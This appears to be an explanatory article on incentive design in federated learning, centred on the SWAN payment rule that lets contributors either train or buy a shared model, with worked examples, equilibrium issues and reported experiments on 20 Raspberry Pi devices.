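If 20 contributors all use the model, their total error is 0.257 when one of them trains it, 0.123 when five do and 0.116 when 15 do. Leaving costs aside, even contributors with little data should therefore train in this example, because they bring variety, which matters most to people who only buy the model.

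Experiments also suggest that a model may perform poorly for groups that didn't help train it. In *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025), the shared model performed significantly worse on the data of a contributor that had dropped out. The drop in performance was smaller when other contributors had similar data. A group can therefore more safely leave the training to others if some of them have data like its own.

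Using every contributor in every round isn't always best. *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026) varied the share of contributors who trained in each round. With identically distributed data, accuracy was around 99% almost regardless of the share. With very dissimilar data, accuracy was highest when 80% took part.

Buyers can also help choose the trainers. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) proposes a market in which a buyer has its own test data and the platform runs trials with small samples from each seller. In an example with photographs, the mixtures of sellers' data that worked well in small trials tended to work well with more data too. A buyer would learn from such a trial whether a model fits its needs before paying for the full training.

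### Selling the model

Li and colleagues let each contributor choose between training the model, buying it and going without it. A trainer from group *g* gets $U(\varepsilon) - C_g + r_g$, where $r_g$ is a reward that may be negative, and a buyer gets $U(\varepsilon) - p$, where *p* is the price. Someone who goes without the model gets nothing. The organiser makes no profit and spends all the buyers' money on rewards, adding outside money if necessary.

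When welfare is highest, everyone has the model, because a copy has value and costs nothing to make. Rewards in the form of better models, by contrast, require the organiser to withhold accuracy from some contributors. The payment rule, called SWAN, sets

$$p = U(\varepsilon) - G, \qquad r_g = C_g - U(\varepsilon) + G.$$

Substituting these into the payoffs shows that trainers and buyers both end up with a net gain of *G*. The organiser calculates *G* so that it rises with total welfare:

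$$G = \tau\,\big[\theta(K_1, K_2, \dots) - L_0\big].$$

Here θ equals welfare whenever each group trains in full or not at all (with an adjustment if the application requires a certain accuracy). In between, θ changes linearly as more members of a group join. *G* therefore rises with each new trainer even if a group's first members would make the model worse, as long as the whole group would improve it enough to cover its costs. When data differ strongly, the organiser uses adjusted welfare instead of θ, since part of a group may be enough. $L_0$ is the lowest possible value, and τ scales the result so that, if the highest possible welfare $W^*$ is positive, *G* equals $W^*/N$ at the best outcome.

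Suppose 20 contributors each value a model at 10, and the best plan is for five of them to train it at a cost of 8 each. Welfare is 200 − 40 = 160, or 8 per person. SWAN sets the price at 2, so the 15 buyers pay 30 in total, and each trainer receives 6 of it. Every buyer and trainer has a net gain of 8, and the organiser needs no outside money.

The price of 2 is the total cost of training divided by the number of contributors, so everyone bears the same share of the cost, as with the cost-sharing payments of Murhekar and colleagues. At the best outcome, a trainer's reward is their own cost minus the average cost per person. The reward is therefore negative for any trainer whose cost is below that average, although Li and colleagues describe negative rewards as a penalty for trainers who contribute little. If the average were 2, a trainer with very useful data and a cost of 1 would have to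 pay 1, while one with less useful data and a cost of 8 would receive 6.

Equal gains might seem to give contributors with good data a reason to leave and train alone. But if a model is equally useful to everyone, and there is no accuracy requirement, they cannot do better that way. The organiser could always have one contributor train alone and then share its model with the rest. The best plan has to be at least as good as this, so each person's share is at least

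$$U(\varepsilon_i) - \frac{C_i}{N},$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error of contributor *i*'s own model. Training alone would leave *i* with only $U(\varepsilon_i) - C_i$. The argument fails if the contributor's own model suits it better than it suits others, which is when contributors are most likely to want to leave.

### What the organiser has to know

SWAN refunds each trainer's cost, so the organiser has to know that cost. In the example, a trainer that successfully claimed a cost of 9 instead of 8 would receive 6.95 instead of 6. The theory allows contributors to hide private information from one another, but the payment formula has no safeguard against misreporting to the organiser. *Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets* (2025) addresses this problem with a market for personalised models. It proves that contributors benefit from each round of training and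 have an incentive to disclose their true training costs.

The organiser also has to know how much the model is worth, and SWAN assumes it is worth the same to everyone. A clinic that would use the model only occasionally might refuse to pay a price that suits a large hospital. Li and colleagues leave differences in value to future work.

Even with full information, contributors can settle on an outcome that doesn't maximize welfare. Li and colleagues state that SWAN leads to the highest welfare, but their formula allows other equilibria. Suppose five contributors with 300 records are already training, and two other groups of 15 have 50 and 55 records per member. All the data comes from the same distribution.

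| Who trains besides the five | Error |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.00067 |
| Only the group with 50 records | 0.00079 |
| Only the group with 55 records | 0.00072 |
| Both groups | **0.00048** |

If training takes few enough resources, both groups should join. But either group joining alone would lower welfare, so when neither has joined, *G* falls as soon as one member starts training, and nobody wants to be first. The organiser could solve this by treating the two groups as one, or avoid it by weighting the models by data size.

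### Tests with 20 devices

Li and colleagues tested SWAN on 20 Raspberry Pis, of which ten had the least data, five had more and five had the most. For handwritten digits, devices in the three groups had 50, 120 and 300 images each, all from the same distribution. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they had 1,000, 2,250 and 5,750 images, and the groups also differed in variety, with one, five or all ten kinds of picture.

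The main comparison is with the best result possible when only trainers can use the model. "Incentive cost" is the outside money the organiser has to add.

| Task | What varied | Increase in welfare | Reduction in incentive cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Cost of training | 352.42% | 93.07% |
| Digits | Required accuracy | 100.48% | 79.38% |
| Photographs | Cost of training | 89.94% | 67.51% |
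| Photographs | Required accuracy | 109.72% | 100% |

Part of the increase comes from giving the model to more people. In the example with five trainers, welfare would be 10 if only they could use the model and 160 if everyone could. The same five contributors would train the same model in both cases, so the entire difference would come from wider access. The reported percentages do not separate this effect from any improvement in who trains.

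Comparisons with two other payment rules are more informative about SWAN itself, because those rules also let contributors buy the model. At low training costs, both produced welfare fairly close to SWAN's. As costs rose, welfare fell quickly under one rule, and no trainers joined under the other, which charged buyers the model's full value and paid fixed rewards. SWAN achieved higher welfare than both, by a wider margin on photographs than on digits.

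The gains also depend on the value assigned to accuracy. The experiments set a model's value at $40\,\varepsilon^{-16}$, where ε is the measured test loss, so reducing the loss by 1% makes the model worth about 17% more. In 2024, Li and colleagues used the same formula with an earlier payment rule and no required accuracy. The increase over the best trainers-only result was 148.86% on digits and 300% on photographs. In the 2026 experiments, digits showed the larger gain when training costs varied, so neither set of percentages reliably predicts what another federation would gain.
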